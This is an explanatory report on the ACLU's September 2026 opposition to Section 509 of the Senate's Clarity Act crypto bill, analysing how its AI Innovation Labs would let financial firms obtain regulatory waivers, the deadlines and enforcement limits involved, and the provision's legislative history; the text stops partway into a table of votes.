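# The ACLU's Opposition to the AI Waiver Provision in the Clarity Act

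## The ACLU's appeal and the bill it concerned

On 15 September 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US organisation that litigates and lobbies for constitutional rights, asked the Senate to block Section 509 of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (Clarity Act), a cryptocurrency bill. The bill faced its first procedural vote in the Senate that afternoon. Section 509, which is not about cryptocurrency, would let banks, credit unions, lenders and other firms under federal financial regulators apply for waivers of those regulators' rules for projects that make substantial use of artificial intelligence.

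The ACLU (2026) issued its press release at 9:15 a.m., five hours before the vote. Some listings wrongly date the release to October. The ACLU wanted senators to keep the provision from becoming law. It argued mainly that the provision would let companies seek waivers from any financial regulator's rules, including those on privacy, security, consumer protection and civil rights, and then experiment on the public without transparency or oversight. Jina John, the ACLU's senior policy counsel on AI, said companies already have "plenty of freedom to do basic research on AI" but should not be free to use Americans as "guinea pigs" in experiments that violate the laws protecting them.

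The ACLU had opposed the waiver provision for some weeks before its September release. Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), a letter of 31 July from 78 organisations to the Senate's leaders, lists the ACLU among its signatories. In the September release, the ACLU took no position on the crypto rules that fill the rest of the bill.

### What the Clarity Act is for

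Two agencies police American investment markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees securities, such as shares and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or oil. Crypto tokens don't fit well into either category. A buyer may be betting on the people who launched the token, much as a shareholder bets on a company's managers, or may just own something whose price moves with demand. Which agency is in charge depends on which of these descriptions applies, and Congress has never set a general rule for deciding that.

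In practice, the answer has changed with the president. The SEC pursued crypto firms aggressively under President Biden and changed course sharply under President Trump, according to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), an NPR report.

The Clarity Act would set in law how the SEC and the CFTC divide oversight of crypto. Under the House version, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Crypto Legislation* (2025), crypto exchanges, brokers and dealers would have to register with the CFTC. The CFTC would have exclusive jurisdiction over these firms' dealings in "digital commodities", which are tokens whose value is tied to the use of a blockchain, a shared public ledger of transactions. The SEC would keep some of its authority over how projects first raise money from investors.

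The Senate's version makes the same split by a different method. It would classify a token as an "ancillary asset" if its value depends on the efforts of the people behind it. The token would count as a commodity, but certain transactions in it would trigger disclosures to the SEC, at the outset and then twice a year. The bill would also bring trading platforms under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

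The arguments for and against the bill have little to do with AI. JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that supporters expect clearer rules to reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Critics object that the bill's rules are too lenient and that it would give most of the work to the CFTC, by far the smaller regulator.

Title V of the Senate text, headed "Responsible Regulatory Innovation", links the bill to AI. The rationale for such a title is that rules written for human brokers and paper records may fit badly when software does the work, so regulators need a way to test changes before rewriting the rules. The U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), a July summary from the bill's Senate sponsors, describes Title V as a set of programmes, studies and offices for testing and modernising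 the rules on "digital assets and new financial technologies", and that last phrase is very broad. Title V includes a joint SEC and CFTC testing programme, a report on automating compliance with blockchain software, a study of securities in token form, and a section promoting encryption standards that can withstand quantum computers. It ends with the AI labs, which Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota added by amendment in committee, according to Citizen Portal.

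PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* offers a commercial reason for pairing digital assets with AI: financial firms increasingly see digital assets, blockchains and AI as complementary technologies. That may explain why the two subjects share a bill, but the provision also covers AI projects that involve no token or blockchain. The July text, U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, defines an "AI test project" as a financial product, service or activity that makes substantial use of AI and for which a firm seeks relief from a regulation. A bank that wanted to use a new AI model to decide ordinary car loans could apply.

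### The six agencies

Six regulators would run AI Innovation Labs under Section 509. They do not include the SEC or the CFTC, the two agencies the bill is mostly about. The United States has several bank regulators because a bank can get its charter from the federal government or a state, and that choice helps determine who supervises it.

| Agency | Whom it supervises |
|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks and federal savings associations, which hold federal charters |
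| Federal Reserve | State-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the holding companies that own banks |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System, and state savings associations; it also insures deposits |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Many consumer finance firms that are not banks, and the largest banks' compliance with consumer law; it also writes most federal rules on consumer finance |
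| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | Credit unions with federal deposit insurance |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks |

A consumer finance firm would apply to the CFPB only if none of the other five agencies were its regulator under Section 509, so the typical applicant would be an online lender or a mortgage company without a bank charter. The FHFA regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves. Lenders tend to write loans that they know the two companies will buy, so a change in how Fannie and Freddie judge a mortgage affects borrowers who have never dealt with either.

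Only a "regulated entity", meaning a firm that one of the six agencies regulates, could apply for a waiver. The ACLU's release may give the wrong impression on this point, because its subheading warned that "AI companies" could seek waivers. An AI developer that offers no financial product, and that none of the six agencies otherwise regulates, could not apply in its own name, though it could sell its model to a bank that did.

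### Statutes, regulations and waivers

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a statute and a regulation. A statute is a law that Congress passes. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a statute, usually to specify what the statute requires in practice.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. If a lender's software rejects a woman's application for a car loan, the Act also entitles her to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which the CFPB maintains under the Act, a lender has not given adequate reasons if it merely tells her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. This rule is inconvenient for a lender whose AI model turns hundreds of facts about her into one number by steps that its own staff struggle to explain.

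Only Congress can repeal the statute. The CFPB can amend Regulation B for everyone, but it must stay within the statute and usually has to take public comment first. A waiver is narrower and quicker. The agency excuses one firm from the regulation, or lets it comply differently, while the regulation still applies to every other lender. Under Section 509, the firm itself would name the regulation and propose the substitute.

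The July text is fairly clear that an agency could waive a regulation but not a statute. An AI test project may be subject to "a Federal regulation or Federal statute", but the firm applies for the waiver or modification of a *regulation*. Under that wording, the CFPB could release the car lender from the provision about qualifying scores, but the lender would still owe the woman specific reasons under the statute. She might not get them in practice, because a statutory duty can lose much of its force once the agency that enforces it has agreed to accept something else.

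Opponents of the provision do not always distinguish regulations from statutes. The day before the vote, nine civil rights, housing and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders objecting to "sweeping exemptions from the laws" that govern financial services (Common Cause and others, 2026). They feared that the labs could erode protections in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, which are both statutes. The ACLU was more precise in referring to waivers from any *regulation*. The text of Section 509 supports that part of its claim, since it lists no regulations as off limits and does not shield rules on privacy or discrimination from waiver applications. The ACLU's phrase "free pass" is less accurate, because a firm would have to apply and make a case, and the agency could attach conditions.

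Opponents usually call the labs "sandboxes", although Section 509 does not use the word. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which firms test products on real customers under relaxed or adapted rules while a regulator watches. Title V includes one by that name, the CFTC-SEC Micro-Innovation Sandbox, where eligible firms could test new financial products for up to two years, with a possible extension. The term comes from computing, where a sandbox is a sealed environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it. A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, exposes real customers to the results, such as being refused a mortgage by a model on trial.

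Part of the argument is whether the labs are sandboxes at all. A sandbox differs from deregulation in having supervision, and the 78 organisations in the July letter maintained that firms would deploy AI in the labs without any.

### The vote, and the two section numbers

Senators may generally debate a bill for as long as they like, so a minority can stall one indefinitely. Cloture is the vote that ends debate, and it needs 60 of the 100 senators. According to Crypto in America (2026), in *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote*, the vote on 15 September was on whether to invoke cloture on the motion to proceed. This would end debate on whether to take up the bill, a step that comes before debate on the bill itself. Votes on amendments would have come later.

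This made the ACLU's request awkward, because a senator who liked the crypto rules but disliked the AI labs could only advance the whole bill or hold it back that afternoon. The ACLU had also signed a joint letter about this vote, which urged the Senate not to advance the AI language at that stage, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026). The vote failed, and by early December the bill had not moved again.

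The provision appears under two numbers. The joint letter cites Section 10509, while the ACLU's release of the same day cites Section 509. Bill Sponsor's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) reproduces the bill as the Senate Banking Committee reported it on 1 June, with "AI innovation labs" as Section 509, in Title V. In July, Senate Republicans merged that text with a companion bill from the Agriculture Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). The two bills had overlapping section numbers (each had a Section 203, for instance), so the drafters sorted the merged text into divisions and renumbered it. The Banking Committee's sections now start at 10001 and the Agriculture Committee's at 20001, so Section 509 became Section 10509.

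The provision appears to have kept its new number. The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026) reported that Republicans released another revision, 630 pages long, on 10 September, and the provision's opponents were still writing "10509" on 14 and 15 September. Section 509 of the version that the House passed in 2025 is a different provision, a study of the illicit use of digital assets.

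The failed vote left three disagreements about the AI labs unresolved. The first is over which protections an agency could waive, given that the text allows waivers of regulations but not statutes. The second is over whether lending decisions made with AI have harmed or helped borrowers. The third is over whether US regulators' earlier waivers and sandboxes worked.

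## How Section 509 would let firms obtain waivers

Under the U.S. Senate's July 2026 text, a firm seeking a waiver from a rule would draft its own substitute for that rule. Its regulator would have to accept the substitute if the firm showed that it probably met a list of standards. The firm could then run its AI project under the substitute until a set date.

Each of the six agencies would set up an AI Innovation Lab or assign the job to an existing office. Section 509 provides no money or staff for this. It defines the labs' purpose as letting firms experiment "without unnecessary or unduly burdensome regulation or expectation of enforcement actions". Common Cause and others read the words about enforcement as an invitation to high-risk trials. Those words alone do not stop an agency from enforcing anything, and the limits that do restrict enforcement, set out later in the section, are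 narrower.

### Who may apply, and for what

Section 509 sets no limit on an applicant's size, so both the country's largest bank and a small credit union could apply. It also doesn't exclude firms that have broken consumer law before. Two or more firms overseen by the same agency could apply together.

The requirement that a project make "substantial use" of AI would exclude few projects. The text does not define "substantial", and it uses the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. A credit-scoring formula from the 1990s arguably fits, as does a chatbot that handles complaints.

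The definition of a financial product is broad too. It combines the definition in consumer finance law with the activities that banking law treats as financial, but excludes insurance. It also covers products from firms regulated by the SEC, even though the SEC would have no lab. The SEC coverage is probably left over from a predecessor bill, the U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), which listed the SEC as a seventh agency.

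### What goes into an application

The application centers on an "alternative compliance strategy", which names the regulation and describes the firm's substitute for it. The firm must explain why the substitute is "essential to the operation of the entity" and how it would manage the project's risks. A firm therefore couldn't seek a waiver without proposing a substitute, but the text does not require the substitute to protect customers as well as the original rule did.

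An agency that read the word "essential" literally could refuse almost every applicant, because few AI projects are essential to a bank that was already operating well without them. A more lenient agency might accept an explanation of why the project, rather than the bank, needs the alternative method. That reading stretches the wording, but a regulator who liked the project could probably adopt it.

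The firm must also explain how the project would meet five standards:

1. It would serve the public interest, improve consumers' or investors' access to a financial product or service, or promote their protection.
2. It would make operations better or more efficient, encourage innovation or competitiveness, strengthen both security and the management of risk, or lead to better compliance with regulations.
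3. It would not present a systemic risk, meaning a risk to the US financial system as a whole.
4. It would be consistent with the purposes of the laws against money laundering and the financing of terrorism.
5. It would not present a national security risk.

A project has to meet all five standards, but it needs to meet only one of the options within the first and one within the second. A lending model that widened access to credit would satisfy the first even if it did nothing to protect borrowers. Almost any software a bank buys would satisfy the second by improving efficiency.

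Summaries of the bill describe these requirements imprecisely. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that applicants would have to show appropriate safeguards for consumer protection, but the text makes this only one of several options. The U.S. Senate sponsors' summary understates the requirements by joining public interest, efficiency and competitiveness with "or", as if a project could qualify on efficiency alone.

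The other three standards would rarely be an obstacle for a consumer lender, because a bad car-loan model at one bank does not threaten the financial system or national security. So no standard on the list directly concerns harm to the firm's own customers. The closest thing in the application is the firm's account of how it would manage risks.

The remaining contents are a proposed end date with reasons for it, a detailed business plan, an estimate of the project's economic impact, and proposed limits on the project's size, scope and growth.

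### The duty to approve

The agency "shall approve" an application if the applicant shows it is "more likely than not" that the application meets the requirements for the strategy and the five standards. This is the ordinary standard of proof in American civil lawsuits, and any probability above 50% satisfies it. Suppose an agency's economists saw a 40% chance that a bank's new trading model would present a systemic risk. Under a literal reading, the bank would meet the systemic risk standard, because the model more likely than not presents no such risk. If the bank also met the other requirements, the agency would have to approve the application.

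In practice an agency would have more discretion than that. The applicant carries the burden of proof, and "public interest" is vague enough that a reluctant official could find it unproven. The agency's approval letter also sets the end date, any limits on size, scope or growth, and any other conditions the agency chooses, such as monthly data, an outside audit, or a notice to every customer.

The agency could also demand none of these. The text sets minimum requirements for what the firm must show, but almost none for the conditions the agency must attach. The same application could therefore lead to a tightly supervised trial under one agency head and a very loose one under the next.

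### The clock

The table gives the main time limits, with hypothetical dates based on the July text becoming law on 1 October 2026 and a bank applying on 4 October 2027.

| Step | Time limit in the July text | Date in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies issue their rules for the labs | Within 180 days of enactment | 30 March 2027 |
| Firms may start applying | One year after enactment | 1 October 2027 |
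| Agency decides on the application | Within 120 days of submission | 1 February 2028 |
| Extended deadline, if the agency needs more time | A further 120 days | 31 May 2028 |
| Application takes effect automatically | When the extension ends with no decision | After 31 May 2028 |
| Agencies send their first reports to Congress | Within two years of enactment | 1 October 2028 |

The six agencies would have 180 days to write rules from scratch, including 60 days for public comment, which is a tight schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine put the bill's general effective date at 360 days after enactment, so the rules would be due about six months before most of the Act took effect. Courts usually let a specific deadline prevail over a general one, so the agencies would probably have to meet the 180-day deadline.

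Firms could apply from the first anniversary, whether or not the rules were in place. However, the agency would determine the application form, so it could delay applications for a while by not producing one.

The agency has 120 days after receiving an application to decide on it, and may extend that deadline by another 120 days. If the extension ends without a decision, the application takes effect automatically. The agency may ask the firm for more information before the deadline, but the text does not pause the deadline while the agency waits for an answer.

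The text has no rule for an agency that misses the first deadline without extending it. An application is approved automatically only if the agency extends the deadline and then misses the extended one. An agency that let day 120 pass without acting would violate its duty to decide, but the firm would still have no approval. The firm could ask a court to order a decision, though that would take time and damage its relationship with its regulator. So an agency that wanted to avoid an automatic approval would do better to ignore the first deadline than to extend it. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and a court might try to interpret the rule in a way that avoids it.

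Automatic approval also leaves a waiver's terms unclear. The agency sets the end date, limits and conditions in its approval letter, but an application approved by default comes with no letter. The firm's proposed date and limits would presumably apply, but the text has no such provision. Projects approved by default could therefore end up with fewer conditions than those officials had examined more closely.

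### What approval and refusal would change

From approval until the end date, the firm's own regulator may enforce the waived regulation only as the alternative compliance strategy provides. The other five agencies may not enforce it against the project, with two exceptions. An agency that helped approve the project may enforce the regulation if the strategy provides for it, and a lawsuit to stop a dangerous project is still allowed. These restrictions apply only to the six agencies and only to the regulation named in the approval. Other laws, including the statute behind the regulation, would still bind the firm.

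A firm can also seek a waiver of a rule that another of the six agencies issues or enforces. It must then apply to both agencies, and the project may not take effect unless both approve. If an agency regulates the firm but its own rule is not at stake, the firm must notify it of the application within five business days, but the agency has no vote.

An agency that refuses an application must give its reasons in writing and then wait 30 days before taking any enforcement action related to the proposed project. The delay would matter mostly to a firm that had already launched its product, because a regulator has little to enforce against a product that is only planned. The firm may amend and resubmit its application, but it may resubmit no more than two applications that are substantially similar to the one the agency refused.

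### A national bank and an online lender

The ACLU warned that firms could use AI to make lending and housing decisions without adverse action notices, which lenders must send to people they turn down. A hypothetical example shows how a bank might replace part of that duty.

Suppose the bank in the table has a national charter, $40 billion in assets and an AI model that decides its car loans. Regulation B requires the bank to give rejected applicants specific reasons, but the bank struggles to extract those reasons from the model and doubts that they help anybody. It would rather send applicants to an online tool that shows them what changes would have got them the loan.

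The bank's "appropriate" agency is the OCC, but the CFPB is responsible for the regulation, so the bank files the same application with both on 4 October 2027. The bank names the part of Regulation B it wants modified, describes the online tool, and argues that the model will approve more people with short credit histories. It proposes to use the system for no more than two years and on no more than 50,000 applicants.

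Suppose the OCC approves the plan on 1 February 2028 but the CFPB refuses it the same day. The project could not go ahead for now. If the bank had launched the tool early, the CFPB could act against the bank from 2 March, 30 days after its refusal, despite the OCC's approval and the pending application.

If the CFPB instead takes its extension and then doesn't answer by 31 May, the outcome is less certain. Joint approval follows the same review process as any other application, and that process includes automatic approval, so the CFPB's silence probably counts as consent. A court might still hold that two agencies cannot "jointly approve" something when one of them has never answered. The text leaves the agencies to write procedures for coordinating these decisions, and they would need to settle this question in those procedures.

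The approval would also change who enforces the law against the bank. The CFPB normally leads enforcement of consumer law against banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Under Section 509, it could enforce the modified part of Regulation B against this project only if the alternative compliance strategy provided for that. The CFPB would insist on such a term if it reviewed the proposal attentively, but not if it consented by silence.

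An online lender with no bank charter that makes the same loans with the same model answers only to the CFPB. Because the CFPB wrote the rule and is also the lender's "appropriate" agency, the lender files one application and needs only the CFPB's approval. If the CFPB extends its review and fails to decide, the lender can start.

Two agencies would thus be looking out for the bank's customers at the application stage, but only one for the lender's. This is a little perverse, because banks already tend to be the more closely supervised of the two.

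### How an agency could stop a project

If a firm broke the terms of its strategy, it would face whatever consequences the agency had written into its rules. It is less clear what would happen if a firm kept to its terms but the project still hurt people. An agency might reserve the right to end such a project, either in its rules or as a condition of approval. But the rules must also require that a project terminate no earlier than one year after approval, so the agency might not be able to end a compliant firm's project before then.

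Section 509 would let any of the six agencies ask a federal court to halt an active project. The agency may sue if it determines that the project presents "a risk" to financial markets or national security, or of loss to a deposit insurance fund or a breach of the money-laundering laws. The standard is higher for consumers and investors, to whom the project must present "an immediate danger".

A model that overcharged thousands of borrowers by $15 a month might do a lot of harm over two years without looking like an immediate danger. The agency would also have to persuade a judge, whereas regulators can often issue orders themselves.

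Section 509 also contains two savings clauses, which preserve existing powers. The first, in the part on agency review, preserves enforcement against fraud, market manipulation and "unsafe or unsound" practices relating to a project. The second, at the end of the section, applies to the whole section but names only fraud and market manipulation. The difference looks like a drafting accident. It probably changes little, because the first clause still preserves enforcement against unsafe practices.

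Neither clause mentions discrimination, breaches of privacy, or unfair treatment of customers. A firm's lawyer could argue that because Congress listed the powers it wanted to keep, it meant to restrict the rest. The agency's lawyer would answer that approval restricts enforcement of only one named regulation, so Congress didn't need to preserve powers under other laws. The agency's reading seems to fit the text better, but the firm's argument is strong enough to make a cautious regulator hesitate.

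The phrase "unsafe or unsound" comes from banking law, where it lets a supervisor act against conduct that endangers a bank even if no specific rule forbids it. Supervisors of banks and credit unions have that power, but the CFPB has no general equivalent over nonbank lenders, so the longer savings clause preserves very little authority over the online lender that the shorter one does not.

### What the text leaves out

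Section 509 does not require a firm to tell customers that they are part of a test or to ask for their consent. In the example, a woman the bank turned down in June 2028 might use the online tool and never learn that other banks still owed their applicants something different. If the test harmed her, the section would give her no compensation.

Section 509 also sets no fixed cap on how many customers or dollars a project can involve, or on how many projects an agency may approve. A firm proposes its own limits, and the agency may impose others. The minimum project length is one year, and there is no maximum. Agencies must write procedures for extensions, but the section doesn't limit how many a firm can have. The labs have no expiry date.

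Americans for Financial Reform's *AI Sandbox or Quicksand* also points out that the legislation requires no ongoing testing or auditing to check whether a project still works as intended. This may be the most serious omission on the list, since lending models can drift as the economy and the mix of applicants change. An agency could require audits as a condition of approval, and it could fill most of these gaps by rule or by condition.

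Each agency would report to Congress yearly, eight times in all, on the outcomes of its projects. The reports would contain combined findings, trends and lessons, but could not name the participating firms or include confidential business information.

The ban covers only the reports. The section does not prevent an agency from publishing its approvals elsewhere or require it to, but the agency must adopt procedures for confidentiality. In the invented case, the first report would also be due only eight months after the bank's approval, when many of the car loans would be too new to have gone bad.

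The section's one rule on data security has a similar gap. It requires agencies to securely store the data firms send them but adds no duty for the firms, which would hold far more information about their customers.

### The stricter sandbox in the same bill

The same title of the bill sets tighter limits on the CFTC-SEC Micro-Innovation Sandbox, in Section 10501 of the July text, than on Section 509 waivers. The sandbox would also be open to products that use AI.

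| | AI Innovation Labs (Section 509) | CFTC-SEC sandbox (Section 10501) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible firms | Any firm that one of the six agencies regulates | US-based firms with at most 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue, and no fraud conviction |
| Scale | No fixed cap | At most $20 million in customer, investor or counterparty funds per firm |
| Number of projects | No cap | 20 a year for each commission |
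| Duration | At least one year; no maximum | At most two years, plus one more if the firm is making progress towards leaving |
| What a firm can escape | Regulations | Provisions of securities and commodities law, including statutes, but never anti-fraud law |
| Time for a decision | 120 days, with a possible 120 more, then automatic approval | 180 business days; the firm may start afterwards unless refused |
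| Public information | None required about individual projects | The firm posts its application and half-yearly updates online, minus confidential parts |
| Stopping a firm that breaks the terms | Consequences left to each agency's rules | The commissions may expel the firm, revoke its relief or add conditions |
| State law | No provision | Overrides state securities and commodities registration rules; preserves state action on fraud and consumer protection |

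Section 10501 is the looser of the two in one respect, because it can exempt firms from statutes as well as regulations, within securities and commodities law. It also lets a firm begin after the decision date "unless the application is denied", which a court could take to mean that a firm may begin if it has received no decision by then.

The sandbox is stricter than Section 509 on nearly everything else. A firm in the sandbox must state how it plans to leave, for instance by registering with the SEC in the ordinary way, and must report its progress every six months. The commissions must monitor activity in the sandbox. Section 509 has no counterpart to either requirement.

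Some of the difference is reasonable, because the sandbox is for tiny companies that may never have had a financial regulator, whereas examiners already visit banks and can see what their projects are doing. A cap of $10 million in revenue would also make no sense for a programme meant to include banks. But these reasons do not explain why the AI labs are not required to have public postings or a maximum duration. Existing supervision is also a weaker reason for nonbank lenders, many of which see an examiner only occasionally.

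### The September revisions

Senate Republicans revised the bill twice in the week before the vote, and neither revision seems to have changed the provisions on the labs. The Block's account of the 10 September text mentions new rules for crypto trading protocols that someone controls and clearer language on credit unions' crypto activities.

Late on 13 September, the sponsors released what they called the final text, which they planned to offer as a substitute for the whole bill if the cloture vote succeeded. The Block's *Senate Republicans release 'final' Clarity Act draft* (2026) lists changes to the bill's provisions on ethics, stablecoins, software developers' liability and conflicts of interest at trading firms. The newsletter *The CLARITY Files* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) reviewed both revisions and reported no change to the AI provision.

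The opponents' complaints are consistent with this, as Common Cause and others were still objecting on 14 September to the ban on naming firms in reports to Congress.

A small edit is still possible, because the sponsors counted 126 substantive changes made at Democrats' request and the published accounts cover only the main ones. But a real tightening of the rules for the labs would be odd to leave out, because the sponsors needed at least seven votes from outside their party and were advertising every concession.

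## How the provision entered the crypto bill and where it stands

Senator Mike Rounds had been promoting the AI labs for almost two years before they were added to the Clarity Act. He introduced them as a separate bill in 2024 and again in 2025, without success. In May 2026 he offered them as an amendment when the Senate Banking Committee took up the crypto bill, and the committee adopted it.

### The stand-alone bills

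Rounds introduced the first Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act on 27 August 2024. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024) reported that it was one of five AI bills he was putting forward that autumn, all of which he called bipartisan. Some states already ran financial sandboxes, and the bill would have had federal regulators run similar ones. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

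Rounds tried again on 29 July 2025, a few days after the White House published a national AI plan that endorsed sandboxes. Representative French Hill of Arkansas, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, announced a matching House bill the next day. The committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* lists four Republican and four Democratic sponsors across the two chambers. The Republicans were Rounds, Hill, Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina and Representative Bryan Steil. The Democrats were Senators Andy Kim of New Jersey and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Representatives Ritchie Torres and Josh Gottheimer.

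The House bill may have been much broader than the Senate bill. According to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025), a law firm's note, applicants under the House bill would name the "regulations or statutes" they wanted waived. The Senate bill let them name only regulations. If Orrick described the House bill exactly, it would have let an agency set aside laws that Congress had passed. Section 509 follows the Senate wording.

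The Senate bill went nowhere by itself. Congress.wiki, a site that tracks legislation, shows no progress after the day Rounds introduced it.

### What changed between the 2025 bill and Section 509

Most of Section 509 repeats the 2025 Senate bill word for word. The table lists the main differences.

| | Senate bill of July 2025 | Section 509 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies with labs | Seven, including the SEC | Six, without the SEC |
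| First applications | As soon as the bill became law | One year after the bill became law |
| What counts as a project | A financial product or service under one of the agencies | A financial product, service or activity for which a firm seeks a waiver or modification |
| Requests for more information | No provision | The agency may ask before its deadline |
| Enforcement powers expressly kept | Fraud; in one clause, also unsafe or unsound practices | The same, plus market manipulation |
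| Lawsuits to stop a project | Against any AI test project | Against an "active" project, even during the 30-day pause after a refusal |

Removing the SEC affects the most firms. The 2025 U.S. Senate bill would have let thirteen kinds of body apply to the SEC, including stockbrokers, investment advisers, stock exchanges and credit rating firms. It also included the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an odd candidate for a waiver because it regulates auditors. A brokerage that wanted to test an AI investment adviser could have applied under that bill, but under Section 509 it would have no SEC lab to apply to.

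The drafters may have dropped the SEC because the Clarity Act already gave it a sandbox, which it would run with the CFTC. But that sandbox admits only very small firms, so a large brokerage would lose its route to a waiver.

The one-year wait is probably the most useful addition. Under the 2025 bill, a firm could have applied on the day the bill became law, and the agency would have had 120 days to decide the application or extend the deadline. Agencies had 180 days to write their rules, so the first decision or extension would have been due about two months before the rules were.

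The change on lawsuits fixes a smaller problem in the 2025 bill, which barred enforcement for 30 days after a refusal but let agencies sue to stop dangerous projects, and did not specify which rule prevailed. Section 509 gives priority to the power to sue. But it adds the word "active", which suggests that an agency would have to wait for a dangerous project to start before suing.

The reference to market manipulation adds less than it seems to, because the SEC and the CFTC bring most such cases and neither would have a lab. The six agencies that would have labs mostly deal with other kinds of misconduct.

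The changes make the provision slightly stricter and easier to administer, but they keep the parts that drew the most criticism in 2026. The 2025 bill, which four Democrats signed on to, already required agencies to approve applications that met its standards, approved some applications by default, and kept firms' names out of the reports to Congress.

The crypto bill also uses default approval elsewhere. As reported by the Banking Committee, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2026) lets the originator of a token certify to the SEC that the token is not an ancillary asset, and the certification takes effect after 60 days if the SEC doesn't object. Senators who had accepted that procedure for tokens were unlikely to object to a slower version for AI projects.

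### How the labs joined the Clarity Act

The labs were a late addition. In the U.S. Senate draft of January 2026, Title V ends at Section 508, a report on foreign trading in digital assets. Title V ends at the same section in the 12 May draft, which Chairman Tim Scott of South Carolina prepared for the committee's meeting, so the labs were still absent two days before the committee voted.

Senators filed more than 130 amendments for the meeting, Fortune (2026) reported. Rounds's amendment was number 133. The committee adopted it 15 to 9 on 14 May, according to Citizen Portal's *Senate Banking Committee reports Digital Asset Market Clarity Act after contentious markup* (2026), and then approved the whole bill by the same margin.

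Citizen Portal uses AI to write its summaries and warns that they may contain mistakes. Such a summary could easily mix up two votes with identical totals. But the reported bill includes the labs, so the committee certainly accepted the amendment, whatever the exact count.

If the count is right, at least two Democrats voted for the labs amendment. Schoeff, in *Senate Banking approves crypto market structure bill*, reports that two Democrats, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland, joined all the committee's Republicans in the final 15–9 vote, which means the committee had 13 Republicans. The Democrats who voted for the amendment were not necessarily the same two. Kim, who had sponsored the 2025 bill, also sat on the committee.

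Accounts of the meeting mention no vote to remove the labs from the bill. Such a vote would have had little point, because opponents had already had the chance to keep the labs out by voting against Rounds's amendment. The full Senate never reached amendments. The 15–9 vote on Rounds's amendment therefore appears to be the only vote in either chamber on the labs alone.

The committee left almost no explanation of what it had adopted. Senate committees often publish a report explaining each section of a bill, and courts sometimes consult these reports when the wording is unclear. Scott reported the Clarity Act on 1 June "without written report", according to Congress Docket, a site that copies the official record. An agency unsure how to interpret the requirement that a waiver be "essential to the operation of the entity" would have little guidance beyond the text.

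The U.S. Senate's merged July text of the *Clarity Act* kept the section essentially unchanged. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine listed the AI labs among that text's additions, but they had been in the Banking Committee's reported bill since June.

The public campaign against the labs came late partly because the amendment itself was late. The July letter from 78 organisations (Americans for Financial Reform, 2026) came eleven weeks after the committee's vote. By then the labs were part of the sponsors' text, and opponents would have needed the sponsors' agreement or a successful Senate floor amendment to remove them.

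### The wider push for AI waivers

Section 509 was one of several Republican proposals for AI sandboxes. The broadest was the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced in September 2025. It would offer waivers to companies in any sector. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would set up a sandbox in which AI companies could test products with two-year exemptions (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

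Under Section 509, a bank would take its request to a regulator that already supervises it, whereas under Cruz's bill a White House office would run the programme for the whole economy. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argued that Cruz's bill would let the administration "dole out favors" to companies such as Google and Meta. It was also concerned about the bill's effect on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 law that restricts the collection of young children's data.

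The objection about favours also has some force against Section 509. The president can dismiss the heads of the OCC, the CFPB and the FHFA, so a well-connected lender might hope for favourable treatment from any of them. But the lender would still have to deal with an agency with its own examiners and rules, and sometimes with two agencies.

The White House had endorsed the general idea before Cruz introduced his bill. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended regulatory sandboxes where companies could quickly deploy and test AI tools, and suggested that the SEC and the Food and Drug Administration could support them. When Rounds reintroduced his bill, MeriTalk, which covers government technology, noted that his approach resembled the plan's.

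Section 509 does not fully match the White House plan. It leaves out the SEC, the only financial regulator the plan named. The plan also called for firms in a sandbox to share their data and results openly, whereas Section 509 requires only combined findings in the reports to Congress. On openness, the plan was closer to what the ACLU wanted than the Senate's text.

Rounds introduced his bill while Joe Biden was president, so it did not start as a Trump administration project. It also had more Democratic support in 2025 than its later history suggests. From the summer of 2025 onwards, however, it is fair to treat the three proposals as parts of one effort.

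### The votes

| Date | Vote | Result | Were the AI labs in the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | House passes the Clarity Act | 294–134 | No |
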